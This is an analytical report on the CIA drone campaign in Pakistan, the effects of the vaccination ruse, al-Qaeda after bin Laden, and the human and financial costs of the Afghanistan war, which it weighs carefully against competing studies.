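The Pakistani public learned of the ruse in July 2011. The Taliban had been trying to discredit vaccines since the early 2000s, and the news made their claims more believable, according to the Cato Institute's *In Vaccines We Trust?*. The Taliban issued edicts linking vaccination campaigns to CIA espionage and later attacked vaccination workers.

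Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, estimated the effect on immunisation using a household survey covering children born between January 2010 and July 2012. They compared children born before and after the disclosure, and compared districts by their support for Islamist parties, expecting parents where that support was strong to be more receptive to the Taliban's message. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they treated the change in districts with weak Islamist support as what would have happened anyway and measured the extra change where support was stronger.

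Vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 per cent on this measure, and more for girls than for boys, according to Medical Xpress (2021). An earlier version of the study reported a fall of 12 to 20 per cent, but the two ranges are not directly comparable because the earlier one was for each standard deviation of support for Islamist parties.

The method compares districts, so it would miss any loss of trust that was equal across Pakistan. It also assumes that vaccination rates would have followed similar trends in all districts if the ruse had stayed secret. Fighting or other events that affected only the Islamist strongholds at the same time could have distorted the result. The estimate includes the effects of the Taliban's propaganda as well as the ruse, but the CIA had given the Taliban a true story to use in a country where militants were already hostile to vaccinators.

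### Al-Qaeda after bin Laden's death

On the night of the raid, a White House official predicted that bin Laden's death would put al-Qaeda into a decline that would be "difficult to reverse". The official described him as the only leader whose authority the whole organisation respected, and expected Zawahiri to struggle to keep the loyalty of bin Laden's largely Gulf Arab followers. KPBS (2011) reported a more cautious message from Panetta to CIA staff: "Bin Laden is dead. Al-Qaida is not."

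Al-Qaeda lost a founder who had attracted money and recruits and was still sending instructions from Abbottabad. Zawahiri proved less able to hold the network together, as Baghdadi's break with him showed. But the Iraqi branch had also defied bin Laden, so his death probably worsened an existing weakness.

Bin Laden's death had little direct effect on the fighting capacity of al-Qaeda's affiliates, which largely ran themselves. Its effect on attacks against the West is harder to judge, because al-Qaeda had already gone almost ten years without another attack on the scale of September 11. The loss of the Afghan camps and the years in hiding had probably done more than his death to limit the core organization's attacks abroad.

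## The CIA drone campaign in Pakistan's tribal areas, 2004–2018

While the CIA was looking for bin Laden, it was killing his subordinates and allies with drones. The strikes began in June 2004 and had almost stopped by 2018. New America, a Washington research organisation, has recorded 414 of them, nearly all in the tribal areas. The campaign tested whether a state can deny a haven from the air without occupying the territory.

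### The new haven

Pakistan had never governed the tribal areas closely. They covered about 27,000 square kilometres of mostly rugged country and had more than three million people, nearly all from Pashtun tribes. According to *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (Johnston and Sarbahi, 2016), British officials had ruled through tribal headmen and never subdued the population, and Pakistan kept much of that system after independence. Residents could not vote in national elections until 1997. Under a colonial law of 1901, the authorities could punish a whole tribe for one member's crime. *Drone Blowback* (Shah, 2018) describes how such punishments turned many residents against the state, though many also resented the militants.

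Al-Qaeda had long-standing allies in the tribal areas. Jalaluddin Haqqani, the founder of the Haqqani network, had lived in North Waziristan since the 1970s, ran religious schools and training camps, and had close ties to bin Laden. Local jihadists took in al-Qaeda's leaders when they fled Afghanistan in late 2001 and 2002. Later estimates put al-Qaeda's strength in Pakistan in the low hundreds. In September 2006 the Pakistani army made peace with the Taliban in North Waziristan, who went on to tax residents and punish minor offences harshly. The following year about 40 militant leaders from the tribal areas and nearby districts formed Tehrik-i-Taliban Pakistan (TTP).

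### Secret consent and public protest

The Pakistani government was at first reluctant to expel these militants. According to Saeed and Spagat's *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan*, foreign pressure and bombings inside Pakistan persuaded it to let the CIA attack the militants. The first strike killed Nek Muhammad, a Taliban leader in South Waziristan.

Pakistan publicly denied any part in the campaign. After a strike aimed at Zawahiri in January 2006, a foreign ministry official suggested it had come from across the Afghan border. But CIA documents and Pakistani diplomatic memos show the agency regularly briefed Pakistani officials. American and Pakistani officials told researchers that Musharraf had offered the CIA a "flight box", an area over North Waziristan where its drones could operate. Some flew from Shamsi, an air base in Pakistan's Balochistan province.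 In August 2008 Prime Minister Yusuf Raza Gilani told the American ambassador that he did not mind the strikes if they hit the right people. "We'll protest in the National Assembly and then ignore it," he said, according to a leaked cable.

Pakistan also gained from the arrangement. Its intelligence agencies directed the CIA to militants who had carried out attacks in Pakistan, and in August 2009 a drone killed Baitullah Mehsud, the TTP's first leader. But the United States also attacked the Haqqani network, which the Pakistani army wanted to keep as an ally.

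The secrecy let Pakistani politicians condemn a policy their own state was helping to carry out. *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes* (Mahmood and Jetter 2019) cites a 2012 Pew survey in which 97 per cent of Pakistanis who had heard of the strikes viewed them unfavourably. The opposition leader Imran Khan revived his career partly by campaigning against them. In late 2011, during the rupture over the soldiers killed near the Afghan border, Pakistan made the United States leave Shamsi air base. Nawaz Sharif called for an end to the strikes in his first address after returning as prime minister in 2013. *The Wane of Command* (Rigterink 2020) reports that Pakistan withdrew its consent that year, but the strikes continued at a lower rate.

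### How the strikes worked

A Predator drone could stay in the air for 24 hours and usually carried two missiles. The later Reaper flew faster and carried more types of weapon. Because these drones were armed, their operators could watch a man and shoot him within minutes, without the delay that had hampered the cruise missiles of the 1990s.

The CIA learned whom to watch from paid informants, who reported where militants lived and met, and from American agencies that tracked mobile and satellite phones. Operators often followed a suspect for a long time before attacking, because his routine could lead them to other members of his network. Even then, they might be unable to strike because clouds hid the target, the drone overhead was unarmed, or the officials who had to approve the attack were unavailable.

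*What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?* (2018), Asfandyar Mir's study of the 2004–2014 campaign in Waziristan, draws on fieldwork and attributes the campaign's effectiveness more to this system than to the aircraft. Mir argues that a campaign works better when a state and its local partner can identify militants among the population and act quickly on what they learn. In Waziristan, both abilities depended partly on Pakistan, which supplied intelligence and access to airspace.

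At first the CIA mainly attacked people it had identified by name, in what officials called personality strikes. From 2008 it also carried out signature strikes, which targeted unidentified men whose behaviour resembled that of militants. These let the CIA attack ordinary fighters as well as leaders, but they also meant it could kill someone without ever learning who he was.

The informants also put residents in danger, because militants killed people they suspected of spying. Militants often attacked tribal elders too, whom they saw as collaborators. No count of drone deaths includes these victims.

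### The number of strikes and the dead

The campaign began slowly, with about eleven strikes by the end of 2007. President Bush increased the annual number to 36 in 2008, and it peaked at 122 in 2010 under President Obama. It fell to 73 in 2011, 48 in 2012 and 10 in 2015. About 93 per cent of the strikes were in North or South Waziristan.

New America's estimates of the dead, as Saeed and Spagat report them, distinguish civilians, militants and people whose status is unknown.

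| President | Strikes | Civilians killed | Militants killed | Status unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush | 48 | 116–137 | 218–326 | 65–77 |
| Obama | 353 | 129–162 | 1,659–2,683 | 146–249 |
| Trump | 13 | 0–4 | 33–62 | 0–2 |
| Total | 414 | 245–303 | 1,910–3,071 | 211–328 |

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit news organisation in London, gives a much higher civilian toll of 424 to 969. In 2016 the US Director of National Intelligence reported a far lower figure of between 64 and 116 non-combatants killed from 2009 to 2015 in strikes outside active war zones. That figure includes countries besides Pakistan but leaves out the Bush years.

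The Bureau and New America agree closely on the number of strikes. Both rely on news reports, often the same ones, and differ mainly in how they classify the dead. If a report says "local people" died, those deaths may be counted as civilian or unknown. The reports are unreliable because militants often sealed off strike sites and kept witnesses away. Rigterink notes that Pakistani media commonly published high civilian counts without evidence, while American officials tended to assume that any dead man of military age was a militant. The officials had drone footage and intercepted messages that journalists lacked, but that assumption would still have lowered their count of civilians.

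Reports also exaggerated how important the victims were. Rigterink found 137 strikes that the Bureau described as aimed at a named leader. Only 45 of them were aimed at someone also identified as a leader in profiles of militant groups that Stanford University researchers had compiled independently of the strike reports.

By New America's count, the average number of civilians killed per strike fell from at least 2.4 under Bush to less than 0.5 under Obama. Saeed and Spagat cite the view that better drones, stricter rules and long observation before signature strikes explain the decline. Mahmood and Jetter, by contrast, cite the view that signature strikes increased the risk to civilians. The decline is probably real, since the rate under Obama stays well below the rate under Bush even if half of the dead whose status is unknown were civilians. Its size is less certain, because a civilian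 man misidentified and killed in a signature strike could easily be recorded as a militant.

*Double Standards* (2021) describes the policy Obama announced in May 2013, which required near certainty that no civilians would die in strikes outside declared war zones. The information behind a strike could still be wrong, and in January 2015 a strike killed an American and an Italian whom al-Qaeda was holding hostage.

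### Violence in the tribal areas

Johnston and Sarbahi tested whether strikes reduced militant attacks on civilians nearby. They combined New America's record of strikes with a US government database of terrorist incidents to track the seven districts of the tribal areas week by week from January 2007 to September 2011. They compared each district with itself in other weeks and adjusted for events that affected all seven districts, such as snow or religious festivals.

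The districts averaged 0.88 militant attacks a week over the whole period and 0.68 in weeks with a drone strike. Attacks also killed and injured fewer people in those weeks, and militants attacked tribal elders less often. Violence did not rise in neighbouring areas, as it would have if the militants had moved their attacks there. But Johnston and Sarbahi found no clear effect after the week of the strike.

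Their method assumes that the exact week of a strike was largely a matter of chance, depending on clouds, spare aircraft and officials' schedules. Mahmood and Jetter give a reason to doubt this. When a group is reorganising, its members travel to meetings, which makes them easier to hit, and they carry out fewer attacks because they are busy. A strike in such a week would seem to have reduced violence even if it had no effect.

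In *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, Mir and Moore (2019) studied the drone programme as a whole, comparing areas where drones could fly with areas where they could not, before and after the programme expanded. The programme was associated with 9 to 13 fewer insurgent attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month. The physical damage from the strikes was too small to explain the drop. According to Saeed and Spagat, Mir and Moore attribute about three-quarters of it to fear. Militants stopped travelling and using their phones, and they began to suspect one another of spying.

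The main weakness of this comparison is that Pakistan and the United States chose the flight area because the militants they wanted to kill were concentrated there. Pakistani offensives or truces there could also have changed the level of violence. Mir and Moore partly offset this weakness with interviews and other evidence about how militants behaved. In *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, Mir concludes that the strikes degraded the groups they targeted.

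### Bin Laden's advice to leave

Bin Laden's letters support the claim that fear of drones changed how militants lived. In 2010 he advised al-Qaeda members in the tribal areas to move to Kunar province in eastern Afghanistan. He wrote that its mountains, rivers and trees could hide hundreds of men from aircraft. He also told operatives not to leave their safe houses on clear days.

Bin Laden wrote these letters privately to his own men, so he had no reason to exaggerate the threat for outsiders. They show that he no longer considered Waziristan safe. In Arsenault and Bacon's terms, the area was changing from a secure haven into a place where al-Qaeda operated under pressure. Other militants moved to Pakistani cities, where the Americans were less willing to fire missiles. Pakistani police arrested dozens of al-Qaeda and Afghan Taliban members in Balochistan after 2009.

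The letters also show that this success was limited. Bin Laden thought his men would be safer in Kunar than in Waziristan, despite the many American troops in Afghanistan. Johnston and Sarbahi's finding that attacks did not spread to neighbouring areas does not rule out such a move, because men in hiding may not carry out attacks.

### Killing leaders

Drones had killed 64 militant leaders in Pakistan by August 2014, 38 of them senior al-Qaeda figures, according to New America. These losses should have weakened the groups if the replacements were less skilled or took time to establish themselves. Johnston and Sarbahi found fewer militant attacks in the weeks when a drone killed a leader, but no clear change in how deadly the attacks were.

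Rigterink reached the opposite conclusion by comparing strikes that killed a leader with strikes that missed one. Her data cover thirteen groups from 2004 to 2015. Of the 45 strikes on recognised leaders, 15 killed their target and 30 failed, usually because the target had just left, had not yet arrived or was only wounded. Whether a leader died therefore seems to have been mostly luck, so the groups that kept their leader are a rough guide to what would have happened to the others if their leaders had survived. Successful strikes became more common over time, so she adjusted for changes that affected all the groups in the same month.

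A group carried out more attacks after a drone strike killed its leader than after a strike he escaped. The increase was 48 to 70 per cent in the second, third and sixth months after the strike, with no statistically significant change in the other months. Attacks on civilians and unclaimed attacks also rose, and groups were more likely to split. Rigterink's explanation is that leaders often restrain their followers. An experienced leader knows that killing ordinary Muslims reduces support for the group, while a new one may lack the authority to forbid it or may be hiding from drones himself.

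This result depends on Rigterink's decision to count attacks by al-Qaeda's affiliates in Iraq, Yemen and North Africa as al-Qaeda's own. Of the 1,849 attacks she attributes to al-Qaeda, only 44 were by the core or its South Asian branch. When she left out the other affiliates, the effect disappeared. She argues that they belong in the count because the leaders in Pakistan tried to control them. But the Iraqi branch had been ignoring those leaders for years, so a leader's death in Waziristan is unlikely to have removed much restraint on that branch.

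### Attacks elsewhere in Pakistan

Critics argued that anger at the strikes produced more terrorism than the strikes prevented, an effect known as blowback. Militants could retaliate anywhere in the country, so studies limited to the tribal areas might miss this effect. Mahmood and Jetter looked for it across Pakistan, using wind to separate the consequences of the strikes from their causes.

Drones are light, and a typical model cannot operate in crosswinds above about 28 kilometres an hour, according to an American military guide. Mahmood and Jetter collected daily wind records for 2006 to 2016 from Miran Shah, the main town in North Waziristan, and found fewer strikes on windy days. Someone planning a bombing in Karachi has no reason to consider the wind in Miran Shah, so if attacks are less common after windy days, the drop in drone strikes may explain it.

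For example, take 100 days with gusts of 20 kilometres an hour and 100 days with gusts of 40. Mahmood and Jetter's 2019 estimates imply about four fewer strikes in the windier set, or 0.042 fewer per day. They also imply 0.184 fewer terrorist attacks per day across Pakistan in the week that follows. Dividing the second number by the first gives the effect of a single strike:

0.184 ÷ 0.042 ≈ 4.4 extra attacks per day for a week

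The calculation is valid only if wind affects terrorism solely through drone strikes. Mahmood and Jetter checked that wind did not predict militant attacks or Pakistani military operations on the same day. But dividing by 0.042 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 24, so even a slight link between wind and terrorism by another route would distort the result.

The method also measures only the effect of strikes that the weather could have prevented. It cannot detect the lasting fear that Mir and Moore describe, because militants who have given up their phones stay off them whether or not it is windy. Mahmood and Jetter could therefore be right about the effect of one more strike even if the programme as a whole reduced violence.

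Their estimate is implausibly large, however. They attribute 16 per cent of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan to the strikes, or about four extra attacks per strike. But their method gives about four extra attacks a day for seven days. Over 420 strikes, that would be nearly 13,000 attacks, more than the 11,461 Pakistan suffered from all causes. The published version, *Gone with the wind* (2023), raises the share to as much as 19 per cent and attributes more than 3,000 deaths to these extra attacks.

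A replication by Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023), *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"*, found a more basic problem. It reproduced all the published results, but the link between wind and drone strikes disappeared after it added a control for the year. This also removed the original study's evidence that strikes caused terrorism. Years with less wind had more strikes, but within a single year windy days did not consistently have fewer, and in 2013 and 2014 they had more. The original study had therefore largely compared calm years with windy ones, and those years differed in many other ways, including who was president and how hard the Pakistani army was fighting.

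Saeed and Spagat also found blowback, but used cloud, rain and the closure of a drone base in place of wind. They estimated that each strike caused at least one suicide bombing somewhere in Pakistan within a month, and that strikes accounted for 27 to 33 per cent of suicide bombings between July 2008 and 2016. Cloud is a more convincing obstacle than wind because it blocks a drone's cameras. The base closure is weaker evidence because it happened only once, and much else changed between the periods before and after it.

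### Did the strikes create recruits?

Drone strikes could also cause blowback by driving people to join militant groups. To test this, Shah interviewed 167 well-informed residents of North Waziristan. Most knew or had heard of someone in their clan or village with links to militants, but none attributed those links to a relative's death in a drone strike. Saeed and Spagat report that 71 per cent said strikes did not create new militants, and 8 per cent said they did. Residents more often blamed coercion by the Taliban, abuses by the Pakistani state and its support for militant groups.

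Shah also used a police survey of 500 detained terrorists in Sindh, a southern province. When asked what had finally drawn them to join a banned group, 41 per cent named unemployment or money and 40 per cent named religion. Fourteen of the sixteen counterterrorism officers Shah interviewed believed that militancy had led to drone strikes, not the reverse.

The interviews are valuable because few researchers had asked people in the district. But many of the interviewees were elders, lawyers, journalists and officials, whom the Taliban often attacked, as Saeed and Spagat point out. They therefore had reasons to favour the strikes. According to Tahir and Ahmad, who reject its assumptions, an earlier article by Shah based on 147 of these interviews reported that many of the interviewees did favour them. Prisoners may also tell the police what seems safest. Even an accurate survey could miss a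 small number of recruits, and a few dozen would be enough for a bombing campaign. Shah's evidence makes it unlikely that the strikes drove large numbers of local men into militant groups, but it is of little use for judging rare cases.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different things, so some of their findings can be true together.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Time span | Finding |
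|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Sarbahi | A district in weeks with and without strikes | Attacks on civilians in and near the tribal areas | The same week | Fewer attacks |
| Mir and Moore | Areas where drones could and could not fly | Insurgent violence in the affected area | Months | Fewer attacks |
| Rigterink | Groups whose leaders died or survived | The group's attacks worldwide | Six months | More attacks |
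| Mahmood and Jetter | Days with more and less wind | Attacks across Pakistan | The following week | More attacks |
| Saeed and Spagat | Days with better and worse weather, and periods before and after a base closure | Suicide bombings across Pakistan | The following month | More bombings |
| Shah | None; interviews and a survey of prisoners | Recruitment | No fixed period | No link found |

Drones could have suppressed violence in Waziristan while provoking attacks in Pakistani cities. Killing a leader could also have loosened his group's discipline even as constant surveillance hampered its fighters. The evidence is stronger for local suppression than for either harmful effect, because two studies with different methods found it and bin Laden's letters describe a fear of drones. The nationwide results rely on weather as a source of random variation in strikes, and the one result that other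 researchers have checked did not hold up after a reasonable change to the analysis.

The main American reason for the campaign was to prevent attacks on the West. None of these studies measured such attacks, which were too few to analyse statistically. Al-Qaeda's core carried out nothing on the scale of September 11 from Waziristan, but that was also true before 2008, when strikes were rare. The strikes may also have provoked at least one attempted attack. Faisal Shahzad, who tried to set off a car bomb in New York's Times Square in 2010, said he was retaliating for them.

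Johnston and Sarbahi's results also suggest that the campaign's benefits lasted only while the United States kept up the strikes. By the time the strikes dwindled, many militants had left the tribal areas, including TTP fighters who moved to Afghanistan after a Pakistani army offensive in 2014.

### Self-defence and the "unwilling or unable" doctrine

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force on each other's territory, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. A state may also lawfully use force on another's territory with that state's consent. In a May 2013 speech quoted in Faiqa Mahmood's *The Efficacy of U.S. Drone Strikes in Pakistan*, Obama defended the strikes as part of a just war, "waged proportionally, in last resort, and in self-defense".

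Al-Qaeda had attacked the United States, but Pakistan had not, so American officials justified the strikes with the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. It holds that a state may defend itself against an armed group on another state's territory if the host state will not or cannot stop the group. Arsenault and Bacon classify havens by the same criteria of will and capacity, which the doctrine uses to decide whether force is permitted.

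Opponents object that the Charter contains no such exception and that the attacking state judges for itself whether the condition has been met. Mexico, Brazil and other governments have criticised the doctrine at the United Nations. In 2005 the International Court of Justice rejected Uganda's claim that it was fighting rebels in Congo in self-defence, because Congo was not responsible for the rebels' attacks. The court did not decide whether a large enough attack by an armed group could by itself justify self-defence.

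Supporters answer that the Charter does not require an armed attack to come from a state. The Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence the day after September 11, when a terrorist group was already widely suspected. Supporters add that if states could defend themselves only against other states, a government could protect terrorists by doing nothing. This argument is strong for the response to September 11 but weaker for a campaign that was still going on more than a decade later. To justify later strikes, American lawyers had to argue that new attacks were imminent, and the Justice Department said in a 2011 paper that imminence did not require evidence of a specific attack in the near future.

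As long as Pakistan secretly consented, the United States did not need the doctrine. But outsiders could not verify what Pakistan had agreed to, and it is debatable whether generals and ministers could validly consent to something they publicly condemned. A court in Peshawar ruled the strikes illegal in May 2013. Once consent was gone, the American legal case depended on the target. Pakistan's refusal to act against the Haqqani network, which was killing American soldiers in Afghanistan, fitted the doctrine fairly well. Strikes on the TTP were harder to justify as American self-defence, because its main enemy was Pakistan and the Pakistani army was already fighting it.

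## What the twenty-year war in Afghanistan cost

While the CIA was firing missiles into Pakistan's tribal areas, American troops were fighting a much larger war in Afghanistan. The United States had closed al-Qaeda's base there in about two months. It then spent almost twenty years trying to keep the base closed, which accounts for nearly all of the war's cost.

### From counterterrorism to state-building

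At first the United States wanted to break up al-Qaeda and stop Afghanistan from sheltering terrorists again. SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) describes how the second aim turned into an attempt to build a modern democracy. Congress created SIGAR, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, in 2008 to audit American aid, and the agency closed in January 2026. In April 2002 President Bush called for an Afghan version of the Marshall Plan, which had helped rebuild Europe after the Second World War. That December Congress passed a law calling for a broad-based, multi-ethnic and "fully representative" Afghan government.

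American officials reasoned that al-Qaeda would return if the Taliban did, so the Taliban had to stay out of power. They expected a government that provided security, courts, schools and jobs to win Afghans' loyalty, so that the Taliban would lose supporters and eventually the war. By this logic, almost any weakness in the Afghan state could count as a threat to American security. In Arsenault and Bacon's terms, the invasion had replaced a government unwilling to act against terrorists with one that was willing but lacked the capacity, which the United States was now trying to supply. Defense Priorities argues instead that a friendly government in Kabul was neither possible nor necessary for preventing attacks on America.

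The United States had about 10,000 troops in Afghanistan at the end of 2002, about 20,000 in 2006 and more than 30,000 when Bush left office. President Obama sent over 50,000 more, and from August 2010 to mid-2011 about 100,000 Americans served there alongside some 40,000 allied troops. Few of their opponents belonged to al-Qaeda. In a June 2010 interview, Panetta estimated that al-Qaeda had at most 50 to 100 members in Afghanistan, or at most one for every thousand American soldiers.

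### The Taliban's haven in Pakistan

The troops were there mainly because the Taliban had recovered. Farrell (2018) writes in *Unbeatable* that they returned to southern and eastern Afghanistan in large numbers within five years of their defeat, and had overrun at least a third of the country by 2016. Their leaders directed the war from around Quetta, where American and Afghan soldiers could not follow. Fighters could cross the border to rest, train and recruit, so even heavy losses inside Afghanistan did not destroy the organisation.

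Congress set up the Afghanistan War Commission in 2021 to review American decisions in the war. The commission's *Second Interim Report* (2025) finds that Pakistan helped the United States against al-Qaeda but would not deny the Taliban sanctuary. The United States could put only limited pressure on Pakistan because it needed Pakistani territory to supply its troops in landlocked Afghanistan, and every troop increase added to that need. In May 2016 an American drone strike killed the Taliban's leader, Akhtar Mansour, in Pakistan's Balochistan province, but within days the Taliban replaced him with Hibatullah Akhundzada, who still leads the movement.

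The haven in Pakistan explains how the Taliban survived, but not why many Afghan villages took them back. *Unbeatable* attributes their resilience to strong ties among the insurgents and with the communities they came from. American conduct strengthened those ties. Gul Agha Sherzai, the warlord who had seized Kandahar in 2001, became its governor and told foreign troops that his personal rivals were Taliban. The British general Nick Carter told SIGAR that by believing Sherzai, the coalition drove people "into the arms of the insurgency". Closing the haven would therefore have weakened the Taliban, perhaps badly, without removing their support in the Pashtun countryside.

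### The dead and wounded

More than 170,000 people died in the fighting in Afghanistan. The figures below for Afghans come from a 2021 tally by Brown University's Costs of War project, and those for foreign troops and contractors come from *The Ledger*, a book on the failure of the war.

| Group | Deaths, 2001–2021 |
|---|---|
| Afghan soldiers and police | about 69,000 |
| Taliban and other insurgents | about 53,000 |
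| Afghan civilians | about 46,000 |
| Contractors | more than 4,000 |
| American troops | 2,465 |
| Allied troops | 1,125, including 450 British |

More than 35,000 coalition troops were wounded or injured in action, about 20,700 of them American. The Brown researchers counted over 65,000 further deaths in Pakistan, mostly from fighting between the state and militants. American drones caused a small share of these deaths.

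All the figures for Afghan deaths are uncertain. They count only people killed directly by violence, not those who died because the war cut them off from food or medical care. The Afghan government stopped publishing its military losses in 2017. Estimates of Taliban deaths are probably the least reliable, since armies tend to overcount the enemies they kill and may record dead civilians as fighters.

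As the war went on, Afghans accounted for a larger share of the deaths. Nearly 500 American troops died in 2010, but fewer than 30 a year from 2015 onward, after Afghan forces had taken over most of the combat. In January 2019 President Ashraf Ghani said that more than 45,000 Afghan soldiers and police had died since he took office in 2014. Some supporters of staying longer called it a low-casualty war by then, but Michael McKinley, a former American ambassador to Kabul, told SIGAR that wars described as low-casualty "weren't for Afghans".

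### The bill for the United States

The United States spent or committed more than $8 trillion on all its wars after September 11, according to the Costs of War Project (2026), and borrowed most of the money. In 2021 the project attributed $2.3 trillion of this to Afghanistan and Pakistan.

| Component | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Defence Department war budgets | 1,055 |
| Interest on war borrowing | 532 |
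| Growth in the ordinary defence budget attributed to the war | 433 |
| Medical care and disability pay for veterans to date | 233 |
| State Department war budgets | 60 |
| **Total** | **2,313** |

The total omits future interest, the care that veterans of the war will need for the rest of their lives, spending by allies, and the damage to Afghanistan's economy. But two of its larger components are open to dispute. Assigning interest to the war requires an assumption, because the government does not borrow for one purpose at a time. Estimating how much the ordinary defence budget would have grown without the war also requires one.

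SIGAR's narrower count is $763 billion for fighting and $144.7 billion for reconstruction up to the withdrawal. The total, about $908 billion, is about two-fifths of the Brown figure. Adding the two totals would double-count much of the reconstruction money, which came from war budgets already included in the Brown figure.

### Reconstruction and waste

By June 2025 Congress had appropriated $148.2 billion for reconstruction. By 2014 it had committed more, adjusted for inflation, than the Marshall Plan gave to sixteen European countries. About 60 per cent of the total went on security, mainly to train, equip and pay the Afghan army and police. Congress appropriated nearly 40 per cent of the total in fiscal years 2009 to 2012, when the troop surge was at its height.

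Afghanistan could not absorb money at that speed. Commanders and aid officials were often judged by how much they spent, and SIGAR found that large sums meant to stabilise districts enabled corruption and increased support for insurgents. In 2020 the Afghan government received about $8.6 billion in foreign grants, nearly four times its own revenue, and could not have paid for its army without them.

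SIGAR identified between $26 billion and $29.2 billion in waste, fraud and abuse. The largest item was $7.3 billion for fighting the drug trade, yet Afghanistan still grew more than 90 per cent of the world's opium in 2018. The Pentagon spent $486 million on 20 transport aircraft that the Afghan air force barely flew, and 16 of them were sold for scrap at six cents a pound. A $335 million power plant was running at less than one per cent of its capacity when SIGAR examined it.

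These figures come to between 18 and 20 per cent of the reconstruction budget. They leave out any waste in spending that SIGAR had not audited or investigated, but they include whole programmes that failed, even if nobody had stolen the money. However, when SIGAR inspected 90 civilian sites such as roads, schools and hospitals in late 2024, 78 were still working and serving their intended purpose under the Taliban.

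In Straight Arrow News' *US spent $145 billion rebuilding Afghanistan*, John Sopko, who ran SIGAR from 2012 to 2025, called the final report a good summary but said it should have concentrated on the big issues and what the agency had learned. The figures support his criticism, since even the higher estimate of waste is only about one per cent of the war's $2.3 trillion cost. Better accounting would have saved billions of dollars without significantly changing that total.

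### Political costs

The war also led the United States to hold prisoners outside its ordinary courts. It opened the prison at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, in January 2002, and about 780 men passed through it. That December two Afghans died after American soldiers beat them at Bagram air base. The CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons, and the Senate Intelligence Committee found that at least 26 of them did not meet the agency's own standard for detention. Torture made it harder to convict the guilty. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed was captured in 2003, but lawyers spent years disputing which evidence his treatment had tainted. His case had not come to trial by July 2025, when an appeals court threw out his plea agreement.

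American officials tolerated abuses by Afghan allies they thought they needed. Abdul Raziq, a police commander in Kandahar, received millions of dollars from the United States while facing accusations of torture and murder. According to the American general Dan Bolger, whom SIGAR quotes, Raziq made his territory completely secure by killing his opponents. This brought some order to Kandahar but discredited the claim that the new government offered better justice than the Taliban.

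NATO treated September 11 as an attack on all its members, the only time it has invoked its commitment to collective defence. Its members then argued for years over who should fight. Many governments restricted where their troops could go and what they could do, which frustrated American commanders. The allies, in turn, wanted more say in the strategy. In September 2009 a German colonel called in an air strike near Kunduz that killed dozens of civilians, and the minister who had been defence minister at the time later resigned. The Dutch government fell in February 2010 in a dispute over keeping its troops in Afghanistan.

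The Iraq war took attention and equipment away from Afghanistan. Douglas Lute, who oversaw both wars at the White House, told SIGAR that scarce drones, special forces and intelligence aircraft always went to Iraq first. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group in Kabul, doubts that this decided the outcome. She thinks the small American force in the early years was already doing harm, and that a larger one might have done more. Her argument is a reason not to blame the outcome on scarce resources alone, although more drones might have helped in the hunt for al-Qaeda even if more troops would have antagonised villagers.

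Officials also damaged public trust by claiming progress that many of them doubted. William Wood, the ambassador from 2007 to 2009, told SIGAR that even early in his posting he sensed "we were kidding ourselves". About nine in ten Americans supported the war when it began. In August 2021, 69 per cent told Pew that the United States had mostly failed to achieve its goals in Afghanistan.

### How many attacks would the war have had to prevent?

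*Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) offers a way to judge security spending when nobody knows how many attacks it has stopped. The method divides the spending by the loss from one attack to get the number of attacks the spending must prevent to pay for itself. Mueller and Stewart put the loss from September 11 at about $200 billion, including deaths, destroyed property and lost economic output, and consider this fair but somewhat high.

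They applied the method to domestic security, but it works for the war too:

$2.3 trillion ÷ $200 billion = 11.5 attacks

To justify its cost, the war would have had to prevent eleven or twelve attacks on the scale of September 11, or about one every 21 months for twenty years. Since no measure stops every attack, the number that would have occurred without the war must be higher. It would have to be 23 if the war halved the risk, or about 13 if it cut the risk by 90 per cent.

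The answer depends heavily on what counts as the cost and what kind of attack the war prevented.

| Assumption | Cost | Loss per attack | Attacks to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | $2.3 trillion | $200 billion | 11.5 |
| SIGAR's count of direct spending | $908 billion | $200 billion | 4.5 |
| All the wars after September 11 | $8 trillion | $200 billion | 40 |
| Value of lives lost to terrorism doubled | $2.3 trillion | $220 billion | 10.5 |
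| Nuclear bomb at a major port | $2.3 trillion | $1 trillion | 2.3 |
| Nuclear bomb in central New York | $2.3 trillion | $5 trillion | 0.5 |
| War spending to early January 2002 only | $3.8 billion | $200 billion | 0.02 |

None of these rows includes a value for the lives lost in the war. Mueller and Stewart value a life at $6 million to $7 million. At $7 million per life, counting all deaths except those of insurgents would add about $860 billion to the cost, and the war would have to prevent four more attacks.

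Al-Qaeda carried out one attack on this scale in a little over five years in Afghanistan. At that rate, it would have carried out about four in the next twenty years, fewer than the war would have had to prevent to justify even SIGAR's narrow count of spending. But one attack is a poor basis for estimating a rate, and al-Qaeda might have become more capable if the United States had left it alone.

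It is also hard to know how much the war, rather than other changes, did to prevent attacks. Airlines locked their cockpit doors, passengers became more alert, and police and intelligence agencies spent far more on looking for plots. Mueller and Stewart assume that domestic measures and public vigilance together removed 95 per cent of the risk. If so, the war could have removed at most the remaining 5 per cent, and it would break even only if about 230 attacks had been coming. That probably understates the war's value, because destroying training camps can stop plots before domestic security can.

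The spending is easiest to justify if the war prevented a nuclear attack. The war roughly paid for itself if it removed a 50 per cent chance of a nuclear bombing in New York. Al-Qaeda never came close to having a nuclear weapon, though, and Mueller and Stewart consider the likelihood of such an attack very small. If the chance was one in a hundred, eliminating it was worth $50 billion, a little over two per cent of the war's cost.

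Another objection is that $200 billion is too low because September 11 also led the United States into expensive wars. If each further attack would have set off another war costing trillions of dollars, preventing even one attack would justify a great deal of spending. Mueller and Stewart accept that security spending could be worthwhile if it made a long war less likely. But this argument supports spending on measures that replace a war. Using it to defend the war itself means justifying one war's cost by the risk of another equally costly war, which the government could choose not to fight.

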